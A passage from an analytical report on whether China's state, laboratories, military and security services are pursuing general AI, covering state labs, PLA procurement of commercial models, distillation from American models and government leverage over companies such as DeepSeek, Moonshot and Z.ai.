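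The planners are much more specific about definite projects. They want about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power, at least 100 gigawatts of offshore wind, a second phase of the planetary exploration programme, and fusion experiments with a burning plasma of deuterium and tritium. They set no deadline, performance requirement or lead institution for general AI. The closest they come to planning infrastructure for it is an instruction to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If Beijing built one and reserved it for a national laboratory, Johnson's reading would become much more convincing.

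ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, and no centralised push to build it. Xi has praised the kind of mobilisation that produced Two Bombs, One Satellite, but has not applied it to AGI. The practical result of the national frenzy over DeepSeek's success was DeepSeek features in products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners.

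Two other accounts support the sceptic's view of where the effort goes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and robots. It names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions who talk about AGI. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected the planners to back robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces.

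Johnson replies that adoption and frontier research support each other. A factory that pays for an AI model helps fund the next one, and a better model gives the factory a reason to keep paying. This plausibly explains how a government interested in factories could also want AGI, but it does not show that anyone has ordered work on AGI. A crash project would need somebody in charge, a budget, a timetable and a claim on scarce chips and staff, and neither Johnson's evidence nor the five-year plan contains these.

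Local governments use the phrase "general AI" freely. Anhui province has a three-year action plan for it, and a national competition there in 2023 drew more than 300 teams. Inner Mongolia held a competition with over 120 companies. Johnson counts both competitions as steps in turning general AI from a distant prospect into a policy goal, but both were contests for AI applications. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". Her example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, which uses the term only because it is good for business.

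A classified order to build AGI would not appear in any of these texts, so their contents are strong evidence against an open national project but only weak evidence against a covert one.

### The laboratories

China's state laboratories work on general AI, regardless of what the planners mean by the term. The 2026 plan makes national laboratories central to a "mission-driven" research system, and several large institutes already work in a similar way.

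**Qiyuan Lab** in Beijing comes closest to the hidden developer that people worry about. China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* bases its account of the lab on job advertisements, a speech and profiles on a networking site. The lab's head, Liao Xiangke, is a major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology. In November 2024 he told a conference in Beijing that large language models were the laboratory's main focus.

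Qiyuan's recruitment page lists a workforce of 1,000 to 2,000, and more than 50 doctoral supervisors from Tsinghua and other universities support its training programmes. On MaiMai, a Chinese networking site, China Brief found only a few former or junior staff who named Qiyuan as their employer, mostly interns and people in human resources. China Brief infers that some of the work may be sensitive. That is plausible, but a rule against any employee naming Qiyuan would produce the same pattern even if most of them did harmless work.

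A thousand specialists would be plenty for a serious language-model programme, but the figure covers the whole laboratory. Since 2023 Qiyuan has also advertised for brain-imaging specialists, biologists and a supervisor for an animal-testing facility. Its advertisements for supercomputer engineers show that it works with large machines, but not how many chips it has. Outsiders know almost nothing about its results. China Brief names no language model from Qiyuan and gives no budget, so readers can't judge from its account whether the models are any good. Qiyuan isn't covert by the usual definition, because it recruits openly and its head gives speeches. It is the clearest public case of a Chinese laboratory that is under a serving general and says it concentrates on language models.

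Pengcheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab are more visible, largely because they recruit abroad. In 2024 Zhejiang Lab advertised salaries of 1.5 million yuan (about $207,000), with furnished housing, a resettlement allowance and yearly flights to see relatives overseas. Pengcheng offered its most senior recruits 3 million yuan in research money and another 1 million yuan for moving to China. It had 129 open positions in February 2025, in fields from robotics to information security, according to China Brief. The state is evidently using money to compete for scarce researchers, as companies do.

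Both laboratories receive government funding. Pengcheng's publicly named director, Gao Wen, is a computer scientist at Peking University with more than a thousand papers. China Brief says that Pengcheng covers a broad range of sensitive research and that Zhejiang may be connected to DeepSeek, but does not establish how. It also suggests that a central body may coordinate recruitment, since several laboratories announced similar events in similar words within a few weeks. The advertisements give a good deal of detail about pay, but they don't show how many chips either laboratory has or how much of its work is secret.

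**BIGAI**, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the ministries of science and education. It works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, spent 18 years running a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the US Defense Department funded some of his research. In 2022 the institute began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI, according to CSET. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". He means that an intelligent system should learn from a few experiences, as a child does, instead of training on huge amounts of internet data.

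**The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** is a separate institute with a similar name. CSET describes its leader at the time, Huang Tiejun, as a strong advocate of building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The academy produced the WuDao family of large models. Of the eight Chinese foundation models RAND listed as examples in 2025, seven came from companies and only WuDao came from a public body.

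**The Wuhan institutes** are the test site for the two main state-funded groups working on general AI. Wuhan AI Research opened in December 2021 under the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with plans for 200 researchers. Peking University and the city government set up a second institute in November 2022, with BIGAI's Zhu as chief scientist. Both are in the same high-tech zone, near two large computing centres. Hannas and colleagues give the fullest English account, but much of it relies on developers' statements and official press reports.

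### How the state's models compare

The Wuhan group's main published model is Zidong Taichu, which handles text, images and other kinds of data. The Institute of Automation, Huawei and Wuhan AI Research developed it. The first version came out in 2021. By November 2024 the developers had reached version 3.0, with a claimed 100 billion weights and reasoning "closer to" a human's. Hannas and colleagues call it China's premium model of its type, but cite no independent test.

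DeepSeek released R1 about two months after that. Johnson, who thinks the state is driving China towards AGI, describes R1 as the first Chinese model widely accepted as a frontier breakthrough. Zidong Taichu had a three-year head start, the backing of the Academy of Sciences and Huawei's help, but made no comparable impression. The Chinese developers closest to the frontier in late 2026 are all companies. RAND credits private firms with most of the growth in China's AI industry.

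Computing power helps to explain the difference. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The centre would need about four months to do that with every chip running at full speed on nothing else. Training GPT-5 would take it over five years, based on a more speculative Epoch estimate. Actual training would take longer, because real runs don't reach full speed and the centre also serves around 300 companies.

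Wuhan has other computing centres, and the city expected to reach a total of 30 exaflops in 2025, according to Hannas and colleagues. If that figure uses the same numerical precision as the chip makers' ratings, it equals about 12,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of them in 2026. Wuhan's projected capacity, which it shares among universities, telecoms companies and more than a thousand local AI firms, would be about 3 per cent of that site's.

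The neighbouring Wuhan Supercomputing Center serves aerospace, genetics and national defence, and ranked first and second in the world on two tests in November 2024. The tests measure how quickly a machine searches through a network of connected points, for example to find the shortest route between two of them. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a machine can excel on these tests without being unusually good at training.

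State laboratories can still matter to companies that outperform them. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, told DigiChina that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States. The companies that could use these discoveries are often too far removed from the people who make them. To address this, Beijing's 2026 plan gives companies more say over national research and more freedom to choose their technical methods. This shift of responsibility towards companies suggests that the laboratories are not about to take over.

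The models that state laboratories have published give no reason to suspect that any laboratory has an unpublished one that beats Kimi or DeepSeek. Qiyuan could still be keeping such a model private, and nobody outside would have a score to show it.

### Other routes to general AI

Hannas and Chang have argued for years that Western analysts pay too much attention to Chinese language models and overlook state-funded work on quite different methods. If one of these methods worked, a laboratory with few chips and no impressive chatbot could still become important.

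Brain-inspired AI is partly modelled on how nerve cells work. In an ordinary artificial network, each unit passes a number to the next on every step. In a spiking network, a unit sends a brief pulse only after it has received enough input, as a nerve cell does. Inactive units use little energy, so researchers hope to run such networks on special chips using much less power.

Embodied AI learns by acting. A robot that knocks over a cup while reaching for it learns something about cups that it could not learn by reading, and it can adjust its movement and try again. Developers often let the robot practise in a simulated room first, where its mistakes do no damage. Zhu and his colleagues think general intelligence requires this kind of experience, along with built-in values that give the system a reason to explore.

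For a 2023 CSET study, Hannas, Chang and their colleagues looked for these ideas in Chinese research. They chose a dozen topics that might lead to general AI, such as memory, reasoning, embodiment and brain-inspired hardware, and searched for them in Chinese and English. An expert helped them select papers, and they found more by searching for the authors' names and funding codes. The final 850 papers, almost all published between 2018 and 2022, were by more than 2,000 people. They concluded from these papers that China's claim to be working towards general AI is genuine.

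The study shows that many Chinese scientists work on these problems. It is weaker evidence of a national drive, because the researchers picked papers that fitted their idea of AGI research and would probably have found hundreds in any country with a large AI community. They did not run the same search on American papers. They also excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and other applications, and acknowledge that such work far outnumbers the kind they were looking for. RAND or Brookings could cite that imbalance as support for the opposite view.

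CSET also reports that five Beijing institutions account for 587 of the papers, or 70 per cent. That share is too high, because the count must include some papers more than once when their authors belong to different institutions. The twelve most productive institutions on the list have a combined total of 883 papers, but the whole collection has only 850. Beijing is probably still the centre of the field.

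Zhu's group is building the most ambitious of the alternative projects, a "large-scale social simulator", in Wuhan. It is a three-dimensional virtual city whose residents are software agents. Each agent has its own needs and values and responds to the others. In theory, an official could test the closure of a metro line in the simulator first and see where the crowds went. Chen Shuo, who leads a laboratory at BIGAI, said in March 2025 that the system builds a virtual society of millions of people. The developers also want to feed it data from real individuals and public services so that it can warn of trouble early and monitor movements of people.

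Hannas and colleagues see this as a possible route to AGI because the system is supposed to help govern the city, learn from how people react, and get better at governing. They expect Beijing to spread the approach to other cities if it succeeds in Wuhan, and they worry about a technology that carries the Communist Party's values into daily life.

There is little evidence that the simulator predicts how real people behave. To test this, the developers could publish a forecast before a holiday or a change in the law, compare it with what the people of Wuhan did, and check whether a simple statistical model would have done as well. Hannas and colleagues cite weaker evidence than this. Wu Zhiqiang, who runs the Wuhan institute, said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete. Zhu presented version 1.0 that October, and a news report repeated a claim that a related model from Tsinghua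 accurately simulates the spread of public opinion. Sixteen Tsinghua researchers published a paper on their system in February 2025, and one of its subjects is how inflammatory messages spread. The paper shows that the research is real, but a simulated crowd can look convincing and still behave differently from the people it represents.

The evidence of central support is also less firm than it first appears. Hannas and colleagues say the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main research funder, confirmed state backing for the simulator in its 2025 guide. The passage they quote invites proposals for realistic simulations "driven by physical processes", in which intelligent agents interact with their environment. It doesn't mention Wuhan or the simulation of a society, and a team training warehouse robots could apply for the same money.

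Nobody has demonstrated the second claim, that running such a system will produce general intelligence. Robots and self-driving taxis show that machines can learn useful skills by acting in the world, but each is good at a narrow range of tasks. The brain-inspired route is also a reasonable idea that has not produced a working general system, and even CSET says that modelling human thought may not be the quickest or most likely way to AGI. A simulator that fell well short of AGI could still help a city government track its residents, especially if it received the personal data its developers want.

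## How China's military and security services obtain AI

The People's Liberation Army advertises many of its purchases so that suppliers will compete for them, and its researchers publish papers and apply for patents. Outsiders learn most of what they know about AI in China's armed forces from these records. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, publishes far less, so there is much less evidence about it.

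### What a purchase notice proves

Suppose a PLA unit wants software that finds warships in satellite pictures. It publishes a request for proposals, which sets out what the software must do and by when. Companies bid, and the unit picks one and publishes an award notice with the winner's name and usually the price. The company writes the software and the unit tests it. If the tests go well, analysts start using the software. Outsiders can often read the request and the award notice, but they rarely hear about the tests.

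A procurement request shows that a unit wanted something and intended to pay for it, and an award notice shows that a company agreed to supply it. The software might still work poorly or never be delivered. Corruption adds to the doubt, since China's leaders have removed more than 100 senior officers in recent years, many of them over corruption in procurement.

A model's name in a request is also weak evidence about the company that trained it. If a unit asks for DeepSeek, a contractor can download the weights, install the model on the unit's servers and keep the whole fee, and DeepSeek's staff might never find out. The officer who wrote the request may have compared several models or simply chosen the best-known one.

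### Who supplies the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, is the largest public study of these contracts. It covers 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers searched by keyword, used language models to sort the notices and extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They define AI broadly, so the collection includes driverless vehicles, virtual reality, logistics systems and factory robots as well as language and image models.

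At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies started after 2010. This matters to American officials because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and universities for military development. Most of the companies are not under US sanctions. The figures could mean the policy is working, though McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether it brought these firms in.

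The biggest suppliers are still mostly the traditional ones. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Among the state-owned companies, the electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker Norinco won the most contracts. Companies without declared state owners won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but only about three each. Some of them must also have undisclosed state ties, because the researchers relied on what the companies reported about themselves.

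Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices with a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That would pay a few engineers to adapt an existing model but would fall far short of the cost of training a frontier model. At $30,000 a chip, the two-year total would buy about 18,000 AI chips, and some of the money went on vehicles and simulators. Spending is rising, though. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent (CSET gives 16 per cent, apparently by mistake).

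CSET could collect only public notices, so its figures almost certainly understate what the PLA buys. They may also give a distorted picture, because companies that do well on public contracts can gain access to the PLA's invitation-only contracts, which are more likely to include the most sensitive work. The collection ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1 and made Chinese language models famous.

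### What the units ask for

Requests for proposals describe the goods in more detail than award notices do. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) read thousands of PLA requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They also wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on PLA requests, which The Decoder summarises in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

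Much of what the PLA wants has little to do with general-purpose AI. Units asked for drones that find and attack targets as a group, robot dogs, underwater sensors for following American submarines, and small robots that could grab an enemy satellite. A drone's navigation system needs to be fast and reliable, but it doesn't need general abilities such as writing. General models are more useful for other requests, such as software that follows international news, works out the political views of foreign populations and predicts unrest. Several requests mention deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, video or speech.

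The PLA also wants AI to advise commanders. The three researchers think China's leaders distrust their own officers, who have little combat experience, and hope software will make up for that inexperience. The researchers worry that officers could rely on the software too much and misread an opponent's signals. A mediocre model could cause such misreadings as easily as an excellent one, and perhaps more easily.

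Many of the requests set short deadlines, which favour suppliers who adapt existing technology. But adapting a model for military use can require data that a better language model from DeepSeek would not supply. For example, to recognise an American destroyer by its radar, a model needs many recordings of that radar, and these are not on the internet. According to the CSET researchers, the PLA lacks many such datasets, including classified pictures of military equipment.

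DeepSeek's name became common in PLA documents during 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents in six months that specified tools built on its models. Jamestown, a research institute in Washington, also found pilot projects and some adoption by the police. It acknowledges that dozens is a small number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, but most of those notices have nothing to do with AI.

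Reuters looked into the same question in October 2025 and saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The defence ministry, DeepSeek, Norinco and Alibaba did not reply to its questions. Reuters could not verify every tender that Jamestown had seen (BusinessWorld), so the count of a dozen is more reliable.

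A few of the requests suggest what units hope to do with the model. In one, a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In such a system, a language model might turn an officer's order ("search the eastern half of the bay first") into instructions for each vehicle. The request is not evidence that DeepSeek can do this reliably while an enemy is jamming the radios.

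### Training on the answers of American models

In July 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters checked these and found about two dozen more, according to the story in Military Times.

The most striking paper came from Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could explain what a piece of software does, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They found a way round this:

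1. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, pieces of program code and had it summarise them.
2. They trained a Chinese model on the summaries until it could write similar ones.
3. They could then run the Chinese model entirely inside military networks, where it could read code that nobody would be allowed to send to OpenAI.

Reuters describes the code sent to GPT-3.5 as sensitive military source code, which seems to contradict the researchers' own rule. One explanation is that the code was sensitive but not classified. Either way, a military intelligence unit seems to have thought it worth using an American company's model to start developing its own.

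Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a much simpler program that sorts social media posts for monitoring and censorship. To train it, a developer might need 10,000 posts labelled "complaint about officials" and 10,000 without that label, which a language model can write in an afternoon. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards.

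Not all of the 80 documents describe copying from American models. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that the drone could keep analysing video after losing contact with its operators. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences used distillation similarly for target recognition at sea. Reuters names no American model in either case, and the teams may have shrunk models of their own. Engineers commonly use distillation to fit models onto small devices, including phones.

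Cheung thinks that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models, which is harder to teach than correct answers, and adapting it for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. He has read far more of the papers than Reuters describes, but the two American models that Reuters names are poor examples of this practice. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest model of its generation. Summarising code and labelling posts also require little step-by-step reasoning.

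Because Reuters and Jamestown searched specifically for papers on distillation, their collection cannot show how often military researchers use it compared with other methods. A June report by the security company Recorded Future (2025) studied how the PLA uses AI in intelligence work. It concluded that the PLA and the defence industry had very likely built tools on both foreign and Chinese models, including models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tsinghua University. They were probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks because general ones had not been good enough.

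China's government rejects American accusations about distillation as AI "hegemonism" and says American firms do similar things. Moonshot denied the Trump administration's claim that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation. Neither reply addresses the military papers. The PLA, China's foreign ministry and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters.

Distillation saves a military laboratory considerable time, but the resulting model usually remains weaker than the one it learned from. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, described distillation to Reuters as moving selected abilities into a cheaper system under local control. A laboratory that depends on GPT-3.5's summaries is unlikely to overtake OpenAI that way.

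### The House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It mostly concerns American companies that use them, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees also examined PLA purchasing records, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) gives an account of what they found there. The records include these four notices:

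| Date of notice | What the military wanted | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, which staff could adapt for local use | Z.ai's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models on an isolated network | Four families of models |
| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber range | DeepSeek |

A cyber range is a set of computers that people can practise breaking into and defending without harming anyone. In the July notice, the buyers wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". That could mean a model that plays the attacker while trainees defend, as in many ordinary security courses, or one that helps trainees learn to attack real networks. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. A unit in Anhui province had already published a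 notice for a cyber range in March 2025, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

The October 2024 notice shows that at least one part of the PLA wanted a commercial language model before DeepSeek's fame made the idea popular.

The report's most serious claim is about Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu. In an annex on the company and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the committees state that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company. American intelligence agencies generally use that phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence.

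IANS notes that the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have wanted help with GLM on a military network, which would fit the 2024 notice, watched a sales demonstration, or asked about a model that Z.ai had not yet released. The visits are consistent with all of these possibilities, which have very different implications. The House Homeland Security Committee's contents page shows the public annex and the next one starting on the same page, so the public account is less than a page long. The report also has a classified annex, which may contain more about the visits.

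Contact between an army and an AI company is not unusual. The CSET researchers who studied the PLA's requests want the Pentagon to build closer relationships with leading AI laboratories, and to embed field engineers and data scientists as well as license the laboratories' technology. If a Chinese newspaper reported that US Cyber Command officers had visited OpenAI several times, few readers would conclude from this alone that OpenAI was building weapons.

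Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that four of Z.ai's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, says has links to Chinese intelligence. This adds to the suspicion about Z.ai. The funding shows that the institute was interested in the founders' research, but not that it directs the company today. Likewise, the US Defense Department's past funding of Song-Chun Zhu does not make his Beijing institute an American project.

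In December 2026 CNN reported that American officials suspected hackers of using Z.ai's models, among others, in break-ins at federal agencies, including the CIA. Hackers anywhere could have downloaded those models, so the suspicion, even if correct, would not show that Z.ai or the PLA took part. The US government put Z.ai on an export blacklist in 2025, and the company says the decision has no factual basis, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*.

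The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are arguing for restrictions. They announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work. The chairmen therefore had every reason to choose the most alarming notices and leave out dull ones. This is less of a concern for the notices, which other researchers can look up and which resemble those that Jamestown and CSET found, than for the visits to Z.ai, where the committees' account is the only public evidence.

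### Chips and the intelligence ministry

Training large models takes many chips, and PLA units do buy some. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, found that a PLA cyber unit had bought Nvidia's A100 and A800 chips in 2023. Such chips are also good at cracking passwords, so a purchase doesn't show that the buyer will use them for AI. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit sought A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a program that guesses passwords by trying enormous numbers of them quickly.

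The PLA's logistics force also signed a 20-million-yuan agreement (about $2.8 million) to rent chips by the hour from Paratera, a commercial computing company. If an hour on one chip costs $2, this would buy 1.4 million hours. On Nvidia's H100 chips, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would come to 5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed and perhaps 2 × 10²⁴ in practice. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about twice as much computation, and GPT-5 over thirty times as much. A few more agreements of this size could pay for a training run like DeepSeek's, though not for the staff, data or earlier experiments. But renting by the hour also suits an army whose units have many small jobs, and nothing in WireScreen's description suggests a single large one.

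In an October report, Recorded Future (2025) concluded that an institute called BIETA is almost certainly affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, which very likely uses such institutes to develop tools for its officers. This shows that the ministry can have technology made for it out of public view, but not that it has had a large AI model made.

The ministry's best-documented connection with frontier AI is helping companies. For at least two years it has run a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain restricted AI chips, partly by smuggling, according to Antena 3's *Cum face China rost de cipurile AI interzise de SUA*, which retells a New York Times investigation. A special team reportedly answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. The Times's sources are anonymous current and former officials from governments outside China, several of which are China's rivals. Beijing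 has dismissed a related accusation, that a Chinese businesswoman spied on Nvidia's chief executive for the ministry, as "pure fabrication". Chen wrote publicly in April 2026 about fighting "blockades" and promoting AI, which is consistent with the reported campaign but far from proof of it.

### Adapting models and training them

There are many public cases of Chinese military bodies adapting other developers' models, or seeking to, but hardly any of them training large general models themselves. The main exception is Qiyuan Lab, which is led by a serving general, and outsiders don't know how good its models are. The other cases involve DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and a few American models.

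Secrecy could produce much the same record. If the PLA were both adapting public models and training a secret one, outsiders would probably see only the adaptations. A unit that wants DeepSeek on its servers has to tell contractors, usually through a public notice. A laboratory that trains a model with its own staff never has to publish the model's name, and it could buy the chips and electricity it needs through a state company under a vague description. Military researchers also have to keep secrets when they publish, so they are more likely to write about a small model for sorting posts than about the army's best hacking system.

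The notices asking for DeepSeek are stronger evidence against a secret model meant for many people than against one meant for a few. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the PLA has a better model than DeepSeek's and gives it to most of its units. Few units would then still ask for DeepSeek, so the analyst might put the chance of seeing all these notices at one in ten. If there were no such model, the notices would be no surprise, so after seeing them the analyst should lower the suspicion to about 1 per cent. If the suspicion is instead about a model that only three hundred people may use, the other units would go on asking for DeepSeek. The chance of seeing the notices might then be nine in ten, and the suspicion would fall only from 10 per cent to about 9.

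The July notice is a little more informative than the others because hacking is the most obvious use for a secret model. If the PLA had a much better hacking model, its cyber trainers would be likely to get it, yet one group of them was asking for DeepSeek in the summer of 2026. Perhaps they lacked the clearance for anything better. But the campaign to get chips, if the anonymous officials are right about it, also suggests that the intelligence ministry expects companies to build the strong models. Chinese companies already have the trained staff and most of the experience, so a security service that wanted something better than the models anyone can download would find it much quicker to ask one of them for an unreleased model than to build its own.

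## How Beijing could keep a private company's best model for itself

If Moonshot finished a model much better at finding software flaws than anything it had released, a security official could ask the company to delay the launch and install a copy on a ministry's servers, which might take a week. A ministry that started its own laboratory would need years and would have to recruit from the same small group of researchers as private companies. This is why Zhang's scenario for ChinaTalk has regulators absorbing part of Z.ai instead of building a secret laboratory.

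Outsiders would struggle to detect the arrangement, because Moonshot would go on hiring, buying chips and releasing weaker models. But the ministry's model could only be as good as Moonshot's engineers could make it, and rivals would probably match it within months. To stay ahead, the ministry would need each later model too, so it would have to control the company for years.

### The levers

A state that wants sole use of a company's model has to obtain a copy and stop everyone else from getting one. Chinese officials have several ways to do each. They have used most of these methods for other purposes, but there is no publicly known case of them using any to withhold a frontier model.

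**Intelligence and security laws** would help an agency obtain the copy. The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security as saying that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 compels all Chinese firms to support and assist the state. A demand under this law would probably be secret, so the lack of known cases involving AI models is weak evidence that there have been none. A duty to assist does not bar a company from publishing its model, so an agency that relied on this law alone would have the model to itself only until the company launched it.

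**Registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China**, the internet regulator, gives Beijing a way to block a launch. Companies need government approval before offering a generative AI service to the public, and officials had approved more than 40 models by January 2024, according to Tempo's *Seberapa Bergantung China Terhadap Teknologi Kecerdasan Buatan Amerika Serikat*. So far the regulator has mainly used this power to control what models say. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* found that DeepSeek shapes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. Aqib, a ChinaTalk writer, notes that the government does not seem to check new models for hacking or biological abilities. If he is right, officials could approve a model that a security service would have wanted to keep, because nobody had tested it for those abilities.

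**Travel limits** keep knowledge in the country. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before going abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). The rule would make it harder for an American company to hire these researchers or question them informally at a conference. It does not directly affect what their employers release, so these researchers can still work on models that anyone may download.

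**Chip allocation** could be a powerful tool, but the evidence for it is thin. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes government schemes to organise scarce computing power for training, one of them under the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory. These schemes were meant to help developers train more models, but officials could use similar ones to deny chips to a company that refused to cooperate, or to collect chips for one that agreed. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The restrictions may give such schemes more influence, because a company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia depends more on chips inside China, where Beijing has more say over who gets them.

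**Informal pressure** leaves the least evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether a launch was delayed by a bug or by a call from an official. Chinese technology companies remember that regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020 and removed the ride-hailing company DiDi's app from stores in 2021. Aqib says model developers talk to regulators regularly, and he expects that a company with an unusually powerful model would seek informal approval before releasing it.

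### State money in the companies

Government shareholdings are easier to measure than phone calls from officials. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of leading AI developers through Chinese corporate filings up to 6 August 2026.

| Company | Stake of government bodies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% |
| Moonshot | 18.1% | Its founder, Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% |
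| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |

No government body appears among Moonshot's thirteen direct shareholders. WireScreen calculated the state's 18.1 per cent stake by tracing each shareholder's own investors. If a city's finance office owns a fifth of a fund, and the fund owns a tenth of a company, the city has an indirect stake of 2 per cent. WireScreen found eighteen government bodies with indirect stakes in Moonshot, the largest being the national pension fund's 7.4 per cent. But investors in a fund usually leave its votes to the manager, so most of the 18.1 per cent probably gives its owners a claim on profits but little control. WireScreen also warns against treating ownership as control.

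The Chinese state holds a tiny stake in DeepSeek through a national AI fund. Under the reported terms of the company's first funding round, in June 2026, the fund was the only outside investor with a vote. It could not outvote Liang, but it may hear about the company's plans earlier than other investors.

The state put in much more money a few months later. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in a second round in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors provided about 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays The Information's figures. These percentages are shares of the money raised, not of the company. Two per cent of a first round of about 50 billion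 yuan is 1 billion, which matches WireScreen's figure of 0.28 per cent of a company worth 350 billion. The state's share of the second round was about 28 billion yuan, which would buy roughly 5 per cent of DeepSeek if its valuation was near the 500 billion yuan that Reuters reported in July, when the company was planning a smaller round.

Corporate records list the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom among DeepSeek's new investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Whether they received voting rights isn't public.

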